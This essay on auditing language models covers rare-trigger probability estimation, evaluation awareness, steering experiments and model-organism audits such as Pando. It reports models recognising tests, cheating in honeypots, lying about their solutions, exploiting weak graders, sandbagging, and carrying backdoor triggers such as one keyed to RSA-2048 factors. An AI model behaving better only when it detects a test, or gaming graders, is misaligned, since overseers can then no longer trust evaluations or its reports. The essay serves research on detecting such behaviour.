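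Someone who could see inside the model might notice the branch that leads to the bad behaviour. Hilton hopes this would make the tester's job easier. The tester could describe a distribution of documents from 2032, with the president's name and other details chosen at random, instead of writing one perfectly convincing document. A good estimator would then show that some documents in the distribution could trigger the behaviour, even if nobody had produced one.

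ARC illustrates the possible savings with a catastrophe that requires three conditions. Suppose that a researcher learns from a model's structure that the catastrophe occurs only when all three are true, and that they are independent. Each is true for one input in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about a million samples each, or 3 million in all. That total is slightly too low, because a one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million samples, but a few times as many samples would give a reasonable estimate.

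The same approach would work on the thirty-cue trigger. An auditor who could see that the model checks for thirty independent cues could measure how often each appears in 10,000 ordinary applications and multiply those frequencies. The estimate would typically be within about 5% of the true rate, even though probably none of the applications would cause the harm. The auditor would need to know that the cues combine in this way and are independent.

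### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that knowledge of this kind is always available in some form. Its matching sampling principle holds that, for any type of network, there is a mechanistic method of estimating the average output that is at least as good as random sampling. More exactly, for any setting of the weights there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the weights themselves, that the method can use to meet this standard:

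(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

Here ε is the error the user will tolerate, and the method may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times. Random sampling meets this standard on average, taking 10,000 runs when ε is 0.01. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because it expects that a method that never does much worse than sampling will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks.

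The principle as stated so far would allow an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, called the context. The method must estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context, and ARC averages the method's error over contexts. An explanation that stores one number would fail because different contexts have different answers.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from June 2026, describes the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose that a network takes thirty yes-or-no inputs, that a rough argument from its structure puts its average output at 0, and that it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method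 would count those 100 outputs and keep the estimate of 0 for all other inputs, giving an average of 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million.

If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is absurd until someone explains why it does. ARC accepts this drawback because a deceptive model's good behaviour in tests could mislead a sampler. But the principle guarantees only that an explanation exists. A more practical version adds that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC regards as a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

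The explanation could be as large and as hard to understand as the network, as long as the estimation algorithm can use it. An auditor might therefore get a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe and still be unable to say how the model reasons.

### An early test on language models

Wu and Hilton tested simpler methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as its next output. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code, and drew every token of an input independently from the same distribution. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536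 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

They tried two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, used gradients to find input tokens that would make the target more likely. One version adjusted each token separately, so it could miss effects that depended on a combination of tokens. The other took a random walk through complete inputs and could find such combinations.

The second kind, activation extrapolation, worked without finding an input that produced the target. In its best version, the researchers split the final activations from each run into two parts and paired the first part from every run with the second part from every run. This gave 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial examples, which they could check quickly by sorting. They used the fraction that produced the target as their estimate. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, much as the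 three-condition example does.

Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling generally did best. This was a disappointing result for ARC's approach, because importance sampling works by searching for bad inputs. The result only partly supports black-box testing, because importance sampling uses gradients, which require white-box access. Hilton calls importance sampling a black-box method in his talk but acknowledges that the label is somewhat arbitrary. ARC's extrapolation method used only the end of the network, not the layers where a trigger might be visible.

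### Better results on random networks

ARC then turned to a simpler problem, networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer transforms it. They track only the average activations, how the activations vary together, and a limited number of higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The average they calculate for the last layer is their estimate of the network's average output.

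They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small error, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers a simplified class of networks, so they also ran experiments on more standard ones. At a width of 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them.

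The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network signalled an event only when a number exceeded a threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30%. With the same computation, ordinary sampling would usually have produced no such events. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly a hundred times smaller.

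ARC's contest to improve on the method has since shown that how well structural methods compare with sampling depends heavily on the network's shape. The first-phase networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods were mostly variations on sampling. The organisers made the second-phase networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give ARC's approach a better chance. *Everything we tried*, by a contestant called 504aldo, reports that structural methods had an advantage of about 200 to 1 over sampling on these networks. Another contestant, jamesrahenry, found across a range of shapes that sampling overtook the structural method at about 24 layers when the network was 64 wide, but only beyond 48 layers when it was 1,024 wide.

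### The distance to trained language models

The 2026 results are for random networks, which contain no triggers created by training, so they do not show that anyone can detect such a trigger. ARC explains that its method does not simply carry over to trained networks because it drops the more complicated departures from a normal distribution. These departures are small in a wide random network, but some can be large and important in a trained one. A trigger that needs thirty cues at once is a plausible example. ARC suspects that the method could use some form of advice, updated with each step of training, to choose which departures to keep.

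Nobody yet knows how to produce this advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees do not extend to partly trained networks.

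David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the approach will ever be useful for real models. In a post also titled *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, all three should occur together about 8 times in a trillion. But untrue prompts may well tend to be unkind. If a tenth of the prompts with one property also had the other two, the true rate would be 1 in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher, and a sample of 10,000 would probably not include one. The model's weights may contain no information about this correlation, because it depends on where the prompts come from.

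According to Matolcsi, ARC usually answers that the estimate need only be as good as the model's own knowledge, since a model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm presumably has some idea of how likely that opportunity is. He spent a year at ARC and still cannot say exactly what it means for a model to "know" a probability. If it means the model's explicit belief, he argues, the problem becomes getting a possibly deceptive model to reveal that belief, and a method for estimating averages over many inputs does not obviously help with that.

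Hilton also describes a trigger that no realistic set of test inputs would contain. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until it saw the correct factors, which it could check by multiplying them. Any distribution of documents that people build today would give those factors an extremely small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to influence training. Hilton suggests that researchers might describe such inputs indirectly, for example as "all inputs that produce a certain hash", even if they couldn't write one down. That would direct the estimator to the right inputs, but only if the researchers already suspected this kind of trigger.

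Matolcsi published these objections before the 2026 results, and Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends reading them. The results partly answer his complaint that the approach had performed worse than importance sampling, but only for random networks. They do not address the correlations or the trigger based on RSA-2048.

There is also a limit on what anyone can learn from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient way of reading its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a model this way, white-box access would give an auditor no advantage over black-box access. ARC plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, before it can become unreadable. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not do this.

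## Models that behave differently under test

Simulation scientists assume that a system responds the same way whether or not anyone is analysing it. They rarely need to say so, because a flood model has inputs for rainfall and soil but not for whether it is being analysed. The text an auditor sends to a language model, however, may reveal that the model is being audited.

Strictly speaking, the model is still a fixed function, since the same text produces the same probabilities. What fails is the step from test inputs to real ones. Let X be 1 if a loan application has a disfavoured postcode, let C be 1 if the prompt looks like a test, and let Y be 1 if the model refuses the loan because of the postcode. Suppose that

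Y = X · (1 − C)

If all the auditor's prompts look like tests, C is always 1 and Y is always 0, so the postcode appears harmless however many runs there are. If the auditor also varied C, with each value equally likely, X and C would each have a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-order index of 2/3, as in a trigger with two cues. But here the condition missing from the tests, C = 0, nearly always holds in ordinary use.

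An edit that leaves an application inconsistent, or masks half its words, can also make it look like a test. The measured change then has two parts. Here x and c are the original postcode and context, and x′ and c′ are those after the edit:

f(x′, c′) − f(x, c) = [f(x′, c′) − f(x, c′)] + [f(x, c′) − f(x, c)]

The first bracket is the effect of the postcode, and the second is the effect of making the prompt look more like a test. The auditor sees only their sum, which can be close to zero even when both effects are large.

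### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Engineers have faced this problem before. US regulators used to certify a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the nitrogen oxide limit in these tests.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the emissions of three diesel cars, which they had measured on public roads with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed laboratory tests on rollers. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the high emissions were not common to all diesel engines.

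All of this was black-box evidence. It showed how much the cars' emissions on the road differed from the laboratory results, but a faulty part could have caused the same gap. California's regulator then changed the laboratory test to repeat one phase of the standard schedule many times, and found that a Volkswagen's emissions rose during the run. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

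Moritz Contag and colleagues later read the firmware, the software built into the engine's control unit, for their 2017 paper *How They Did It*. They found that the firmware compared the distance driven since the engine started with stored curves that matched official test schedules. When the car departed from the curves, the firmware switched to settings that cleaned the exhaust less. Their automated search of about 900 firmware images flagged a possible device of this kind in more than 400, which spanned eight years. They also found that a Fiat Chrysler car used a different design, based on the time since the engine started.

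Regulators needed road tests to measure how much pollution came out of the exhaust. They also needed the firmware, because road tests of three cars could not have revealed the exact condition or how many other models shared it. The road tests came first because they gave people a reason to read the code.

The comparison with language models has limits. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote their test detector, in code that a skilled reader could follow. Training may lead a language model to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and no line of code specifies that behavior.

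### How often models recognise a test

Developers now look for evaluation awareness and report it in system cards, which document a new model's abilities and safety. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes awareness that the model puts into words from awareness that appears only in its activations. To detect the second kind, the researchers used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes an activation in ordinary language. They applied it at the point just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write.

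The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another AI model invents a situation, plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers first removed audits that openly mentioned testing. In one of the remaining audits, a user of an illegal online market asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation as though the request were real, but the verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

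Across the audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found signs of awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. The difference suggests that the model was responding to something about the audits. However, the coding sessions also differed from the audits in subject and stakes, and Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes situations.

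About 29% of individual conversations contained some unspoken awareness of being tested, but most complete investigations did, and each of those can include many conversations. Some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed the test more openly, which may have raised the share for investigations.

Later cards used other measures, so the rows in this table are not all comparable.

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Share |
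|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Audit turns with awareness, spoken or unspoken | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | The same, in real coding sessions | 0.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | Audit transcripts with spoken awareness | About 6% |
| Opus 5 | Audit transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The last four figures come from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the November card for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to something the model chose to do. Taken literally, the scores mean that awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the audits, but the judge only inferred this influence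 from the readings. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no information on whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases from an early version of the model in which readings of its internals indicated that it thought it was being tested. In some, the model never mentioned the test and behaved well. In others, the readings suggested that it took the situation to be fake and an invitation to do something unauthorised, and it went ahead. A bad test result may therefore exaggerate the danger, and a good one may hide it. Most of these cases came from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

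Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 examines which audits the model can tell apart from real use. The researchers used probes to score how strongly the model's activations pointed in directions associated with testing. They also asked the model at the end of each transcript how likely it was that the transcript was a synthetic test. For each measure, they calculated the chance that a random audit would score higher than a random real session, with 50% meaning that the measure could not separate the two.

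The probes and the model's own ratings both separated real sessions from audits in which an AI had simulated everything, including the results of the model's actions. Their results differed on more realistic audits. The ratings could separate real sessions from audits built out of real sessions, but the probes could not. The ratings failed on audits that placed invented scenarios in a working coding environment, where the probes did better. Part of the difference comes from the comparison sets, because the real sessions used for the first kind of realistic audit were not Sonnet 5's own. The card also warns that probes may detect something other than awareness, and that a model may start to consider realism only when asked about it. A probe also agreed only weakly with the verbalizer on Mythos Preview.

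A tester can therefore use these measures to find and improve unrealistic audits, but should not treat any of the percentages as the true rate of awareness. The measures also do not show how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. Researchers have to intervene experimentally to find that out.

### Varying the signs of a test

The simplest experiment is a sensitivity analysis that varies the context. The tester gives the model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested, then compares its behaviour.

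Two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the researcher peralice tested it in a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one condition, peralice added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

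| Model | Runs with cheating, no added line | Runs with cheating, line added |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

These figures can be converted into a first-order index. Let Y be 1 if the model cheats and 0 otherwise, and suppose that half the runs include the line. For Fable 5.2, the average of Y is 0.205, so its variance is 0.205 × 0.795 = 0.163. The two conditions each differ from the average by 0.135, which contributes a variance of 0.135² = 0.018. The line's index is therefore 0.018/0.163, or about 11%. For Fable 5.1 it is about 0.2%. The rest of the variance is between runs with the same prompt. The line prevented about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating, even though its index is only 11%.

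peralice calls the work very tentative. It was expensive enough that the comparison covered only one change to the prompt, chosen because it had looked most revealing in earlier work. The line might also have worked for reasons other than revealing a test, for instance by reminding the model that its conduct mattered. A second control, with a line of similar length that mentioned conduct but no benchmark, would help to separate these explanations.

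The rate in real use may also differ from 34%, because the honeypot may have looked like a test even without the line. Across a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions, but it looked so honest that peralice first suspected the automated graders of raising false alarms. It also cheated on a task from another benchmark, which was not designed as a trap but had exploitable flaws. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, so its low cheating rate in honeypots was a poor guide to its behavior on tasks that did not resemble them.

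The main weakness of this design is that testers vary only the cues they think of, so finding no effect from those cues is little evidence about the others. West Virginia's researchers didn't need to know that Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel to detect tests, because driving on a road changed every cue at once. A language-model tester who removes the word "benchmark" may leave other cues, such as an implausible file name or a company with no history. Anthropic lists flaws in its simulated computers among the blind spots of its audits, since they can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

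The bank could run the equivalent of a road test by studying the model's actual refusals, but real applicants from different postcodes also differ in income and much else, so it would lose the control that made the postcode test informative. A compromise is to copy recent applications, change the postcode and its matching details, and send the copies through the ordinary system among genuine ones. Anthropic's results give some support to building tests from real sessions, but many dangerous situations may have no real session to copy.

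A prompt can also wrongly tell a model that a real environment is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### Altering the representation of being tested

Researchers with white-box access can try to suppress the model's recognition of the test without changing the prompt. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview in the following steps.

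1. Write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the concept of interest. In one set, an agent either recognises that it is being tested or does not. A second set concerned whether anyone was monitoring the outputs, and a third concerned agents that behave differently when observed.
2. Record the activations for both halves of each pair, and subtract one from the other to get a direction v.
3. Run the audits again, subtracting a little of v from the activations h at every layer:

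h′ = h − 0.1 · v

The researchers scaled v so that a full-strength change would be about as large as a typical activation in the middle layer. They could subtract roughly a tenth of that before the model began to produce noticeably strange text.

4. Repeat the procedure with control directions from pairs that have nothing to do with testing, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

Suppressing the three directions, a method closely related to activation patching, made the model mention testing less often and behave moderately worse. The largest increase in misbehavior was in helping users with harmful requests. Obeying harmful instructions from the company deploying the model and deceiving users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with its awareness of testing suppressed, the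 model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did normally.

This is the best evidence here that recognising a test improved a model's behaviour, because the prompts stayed the same and the control directions had either smaller effects or effects the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The model also showed no drastic misconduct, which is somewhat reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how thoroughly the intervention removed the recognition. The model still sometimes said it was being tested, and the network may represent testing in other directions that the prompt pairs did not capture. A stronger intervention might have removed more of the recognition, but it would also have damaged the model's ordinary functioning.

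Subtracting v could also have side effects. If a prompt in which an agent recognises a test contains more suspicion than the prompt it is paired with, v would include suspicion. Subtracting it would then make the model more trusting of users with harmful requests, even if awareness of the test had played no part. The control using trains accounts for disturbing the network in general, but not for removing suspicion. A better control would be a direction for suspicion of a user in a plainly real situation.

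Other experiments in the same card show that a direction's label can be misleading. The researchers found a feature for unsafe and risky code and amplified it in a case where the model had been hunting for passwords. The model often stopped and refused the task as unsafe instead of hunting more. Suppressing the feature also reduced the hunting, apparently because the model no longer considered it. In some other cases, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Testing only one strength, like taking only one step in a one-at-a-time analysis, could therefore give the wrong sign for the effect.

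Changing one concept also affected seemingly unrelated ones. Amplifying directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while amplifying frustration had the opposite effect. Researchers who alter one direction should therefore check a range of behaviours, including some that should stay the same.

The two designs have different weaknesses, so combining them would be useful. A researcher could add the benchmark line to the prompt and then suppress the model's representation of being tested. Suppression should bring back much of the cheating if the line works by making the model recognise a test, and less of it if the line works as a reminder to behave.

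### Long runs of an agent

A model working as an agent would be harder to analyse than a flood simulation even if it ignored every sign of a test. An agent takes many steps, and each step depends on the results of the earlier ones. Suppose an edit to the first instruction has a 1% chance of changing the choice at each step. The chance that the original and edited runs still match after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After they diverge, a step in one run may have nothing in common with the same-numbered step in the other.

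Random choices during a run can make a sensitivity index hard to interpret. Let X be 1 or −1 depending on a trivial edit, let R be 1 or −1 with equal probability depending on the random choices, and let the outcome be X · R, where 1 is success and −1 is failure. The edit reverses the outcome of every run, so its total-order index is 1. But the success rate is one half both with and without the edit, so its first-order index is 0. In this case, the large total-order index reflects the unpredictability of single runs and is not evidence that the edit is harmful.

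Safety testers should therefore compare failure rates over many complete runs, which takes a lot of computation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 7%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,200 runs of each version.

A cheaper method is to start partway through. Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that action, and let the model continue many times. When it stopped to deliberate, it was generally less likely to do the damage. The results concern one part of this sum, over all the situations s that a run might reach:

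chance of harm = Σ (chance of reaching s) × (chance of harm from s)

Restarting an agent from a recorded situation shows how it behaves from that point, but not how often it gets into that situation, which may depend on an instruction a hundred steps earlier.

A sensitivity index measured in short conversations describes how the model responds to a single prompt, and so its likely first step, but it doesn't carry over to the end of a long run. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 included about 4,100 investigations, but the company acknowledges that its coverage of very long runs is limited. Such runs can also involve compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of the record with a shorter version, and this can change how a model acts. When several AI agents work together, each agent's choices become inputs to the others. In the audits, a single investigator model plays all the other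 agents, which may not reproduce how they would interact in practice.

### Memory and tools

Some systems save notes from one conversation for use in the next. If the loan assistant does this, notes on the auditor's earlier tests become part of the input to later ones. The assistant might have a note about the first version of an application and give the second version the same verdict for consistency, which would make the postcode look less important than it is. The tests would also no longer be independent, so the rule of three would not apply.

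If the auditor erases the memory before every test, the results describe an assistant with no history, which few customers may use. It would be better to collect memories from real use and restore a randomly chosen one for each pair of runs, so that both versions of an application are tested with the same memory. The index then averages over realistic histories and remains informative as long as later memories resemble those in the sample.

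Tools add inputs that the auditor does not control. The assistant might look up house prices, which change every month. An auditor can record each lookup's results and replay them, and the index then measures how the model uses the postcode given those prices. If prices collapse, the index still holds for the old prices, but the bank needs new runs with the new ones. Tools can also help a model recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the web, identified the benchmark it was taking.

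When safety filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model may take over the conversation. Anthropic ran its audit with this arrangement on and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures. Editing a prompt could therefore change the answer by triggering a filter and switching models, and an auditor who saw only the text would attribute the change to the original model. A sensitivity index for the whole system still correctly describes what users receive, but it doesn't support definite conclusions about either model alone.

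### Retraining after the analysis

Retraining changes the function itself. Fable 5.2 appeared ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and in peralice's experiment the index of the added line rose from 0.2% for Fable 5.1 to 11% for Fable 5.2. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice had published a post arguing that models often do not stop cheating when a test is obvious, which was a reasonable conclusion about the models then available.

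Some behaviours can also become more common while others become less common. Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off before the misconduct, and compared how the finished model and an earlier version, a text predictor not yet trained as an assistant, continued them. The finished model cheated on tasks and exceeded instructions more often, but deceived and took destructive actions somewhat less often. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from a model already trained as an assistant, and it is unclear what would count as natural behaviour for the earlier version.

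White-box findings also go out of date. The same researchers found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during the later training, so a direction that suppressed awareness in one version might do something else in the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that reasoning about being graded increased during training. A measurement from an early version may therefore understate how much the released model reasons about being graded.

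A sensitivity index for the old version remains true of that version, which matters if the refused applicant appeals against one of its decisions. For the new version it is only a hypothesis, though the auditor can use it to decide which factors to test first and as a baseline for measuring change. The auditor should rerun the original tests and add some new ones, because the new version may have been trained on the originals, which would make it more likely to recognise them.

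## Experiments that look for hidden rules and deception

When an auditor explains why a commercial model refused a loan, there is no known correct answer to check the explanation against. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately given a hidden rule or aim, and test whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it. The researchers can then count how often each method finds the right answer and how often it raises a false alarm.

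### What would count as deception

A model can deceive by giving a false reason for its answer. Suppose the loan model writes that the applicant's debts were too high when the postcode determined its decision. An auditor can establish this with input tests alone, by showing that changing the postcode reverses the decision, that changing the debts makes little difference, and that the explanation never mentions the postcode. The auditor would have to examine the model's internals to show that it represented the real reason while writing the false one.

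A concealed aim is harder to establish. The loan model might steer applicants towards the bank's own insurance and deny doing so when asked. One odd recommendation is weak evidence, because an ordinary mistake could produce it. The auditor needs both the denial and a pattern across many situations that the aim predicts and simpler explanations do not.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model that scores badly on a test of hacking skill may lack the skill, misunderstand the question or hold back. To identify sandbagging, the auditor has to show that the model can do the task under some other condition, without teaching it the task. In most experiments, researchers trained the model to fail, so "deliberate" means only that the failure depends on the conditions and not on a lack of ability, and the model needs no motive.

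### Pando: 720 models with hidden rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compares what auditors learn from a model's answers with what they learn from tools that read its internals. Each model answers yes or no to a description with ten fields, five binary and five numeric. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given details such as its brand, colour and price. The other two scenarios concern choosing films and violating a safety policy under different levels of oversight.

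The answer follows a hidden decision tree, a set of questions in which each reply determines the next question. One path might be "if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70, answer yes". Each tree uses one to four fields and ignores the rest. For each tree, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples and kept the copy only if it followed the tree more than 95% of the time.

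They also varied how the models learned to explain their answers. A third learned to give the true reason after each answer, and another third had no training in explanation. The rest still decided by the real tree but learned to give reasons from a different tree that shared no fields with it. There were 20 models for each combination of scenario, tree depth and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

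The explanations matter because an interpretability tool can look useful when a simple question would have produced the same information. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the auditor already has from the examples, the explanation and the input itself. If I is 0, the tool cannot improve the best possible prediction. If I is 0.005 nats (the formula's unit), or about 0.007 bits, the gain is at most 5 percentage points.

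Each audit had four steps.

1. Pick ten of 100 descriptions at random and record the model's answers.
2. Give these examples to GPT-5.1, with the output of at most one tool on the same ten descriptions, and ask it to state the rule.
3. Have GPT-4.1 apply the stated rule to the other 90 descriptions.
4. Count how often the result matches the model's real answer.

The auditor asked a model for its reason by supplying the model's own answer followed by "because" and letting the model finish the sentence. The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly.

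| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None, but a program searches for matching trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

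Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but did worse than using the examples alone when its explanations were false. A real auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of model is answering. Relevance patching helped in all three cases, while features and circuits gave no reliable benefit. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the small differences between using features or circuits and using the examples alone may be noise.

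The last row weakens the case for white-box access. The program used only the ten answers and no language model. It took a vote among decision trees that fitted those answers, so it had the advantage of a built-in, correct assumption that the rule was a tree. Even so, it achieved almost half of relevance patching's gain when there were no explanations, and nearly all of it when the explanations were false. Some of the tool's apparent value may therefore come from GPT-5.1 making poor use of the examples.

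Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right fields than with predicting the answers. Zhong and colleagues scored each stated rule on whether it named the true fields and left out the others. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4%, while the examples alone scored 61.6%. But knowing which fields a rule uses does not reveal its thresholds. For rules with four fields, every language-model auditor predicted between 57% and 61% of answers correctly, and copying the answer of the most similar example did about as well.

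### What the tools were measuring

Zhong and colleagues then investigated why most of the tools had not helped. Each tool gives every field a score on every input. For 80 of the car-buying models and the five fields with two possible values, they measured how much of the variance in these scores depended on which field was scored, on the field's value, and on whether the hidden rule used the field.

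| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Autoencoder features ranked by gradient | Under 1% | 0% | Under 1% |

The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into predictions of the next word. Its scores mostly reflected which field was scored, such as brand or colour, and hardly changed when the rule did. An auditor could learn from them that the model had read the brand, but not whether the brand affected its decision. The autoencoder scores reflected almost none of the three. The comparison did not include circuit tracing.

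The two tools that helped, gradients and relevance patching, both measure sensitivity. The gradient here is a local derivative of the score for "yes" relative to "no". Relevance patching modifies the gradient to estimate the results of activation patching without running every patch. So the successful audits used sensitivity analysis, but a kind that requires the model's weights. This result partly supports both sides of the dispute about input testing.

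A black-box auditor could measure the same dependence by changing one field at a time, but the experiment did not allow this because every auditor received the same ten random examples. Ten gradients cover all ten fields on all ten inputs. A black-box auditor would need about 100 more queries to do the same, and would detect a field's influence only when the change was large enough to flip the model's yes-or-no answer.

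The advantage of relevance patching was about 10 percentage points with three examples and narrowed as the number of examples rose towards 50. When Zhong and colleagues trained more models on descriptions in a fixed key-value format, plain gradients did slightly better than relevance patching (77.9% against 76.8%), and both beat the examples alone (71.6%).

The models were small, their rules were simple, and every relevant fact had a labelled field. The autoencoders came from earlier work on Gemma 2, so they may have had no feature for a rule that fine-tuning added later. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the audit, but its best version was only 1 to 2 points better than relevance patching at predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve harder problems. Their argument is reasonable for problems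 of the same kind, but features might still be useful when the cause is something other than a labelled field, such as a model's belief that it is being tested.

### Auditors who choose their own queries

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) let the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, choose the inputs. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. A flawed copy might underestimate the risk for one group, reverse the effect of a known risk factor, or predict a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra could write code to query the models freely, but could not see their weights.

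The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversals. Liu and Yang also repeated the audit on two unflawed neural networks, this time giving the auditor access to the weights. Its description then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% when it used queries alone.

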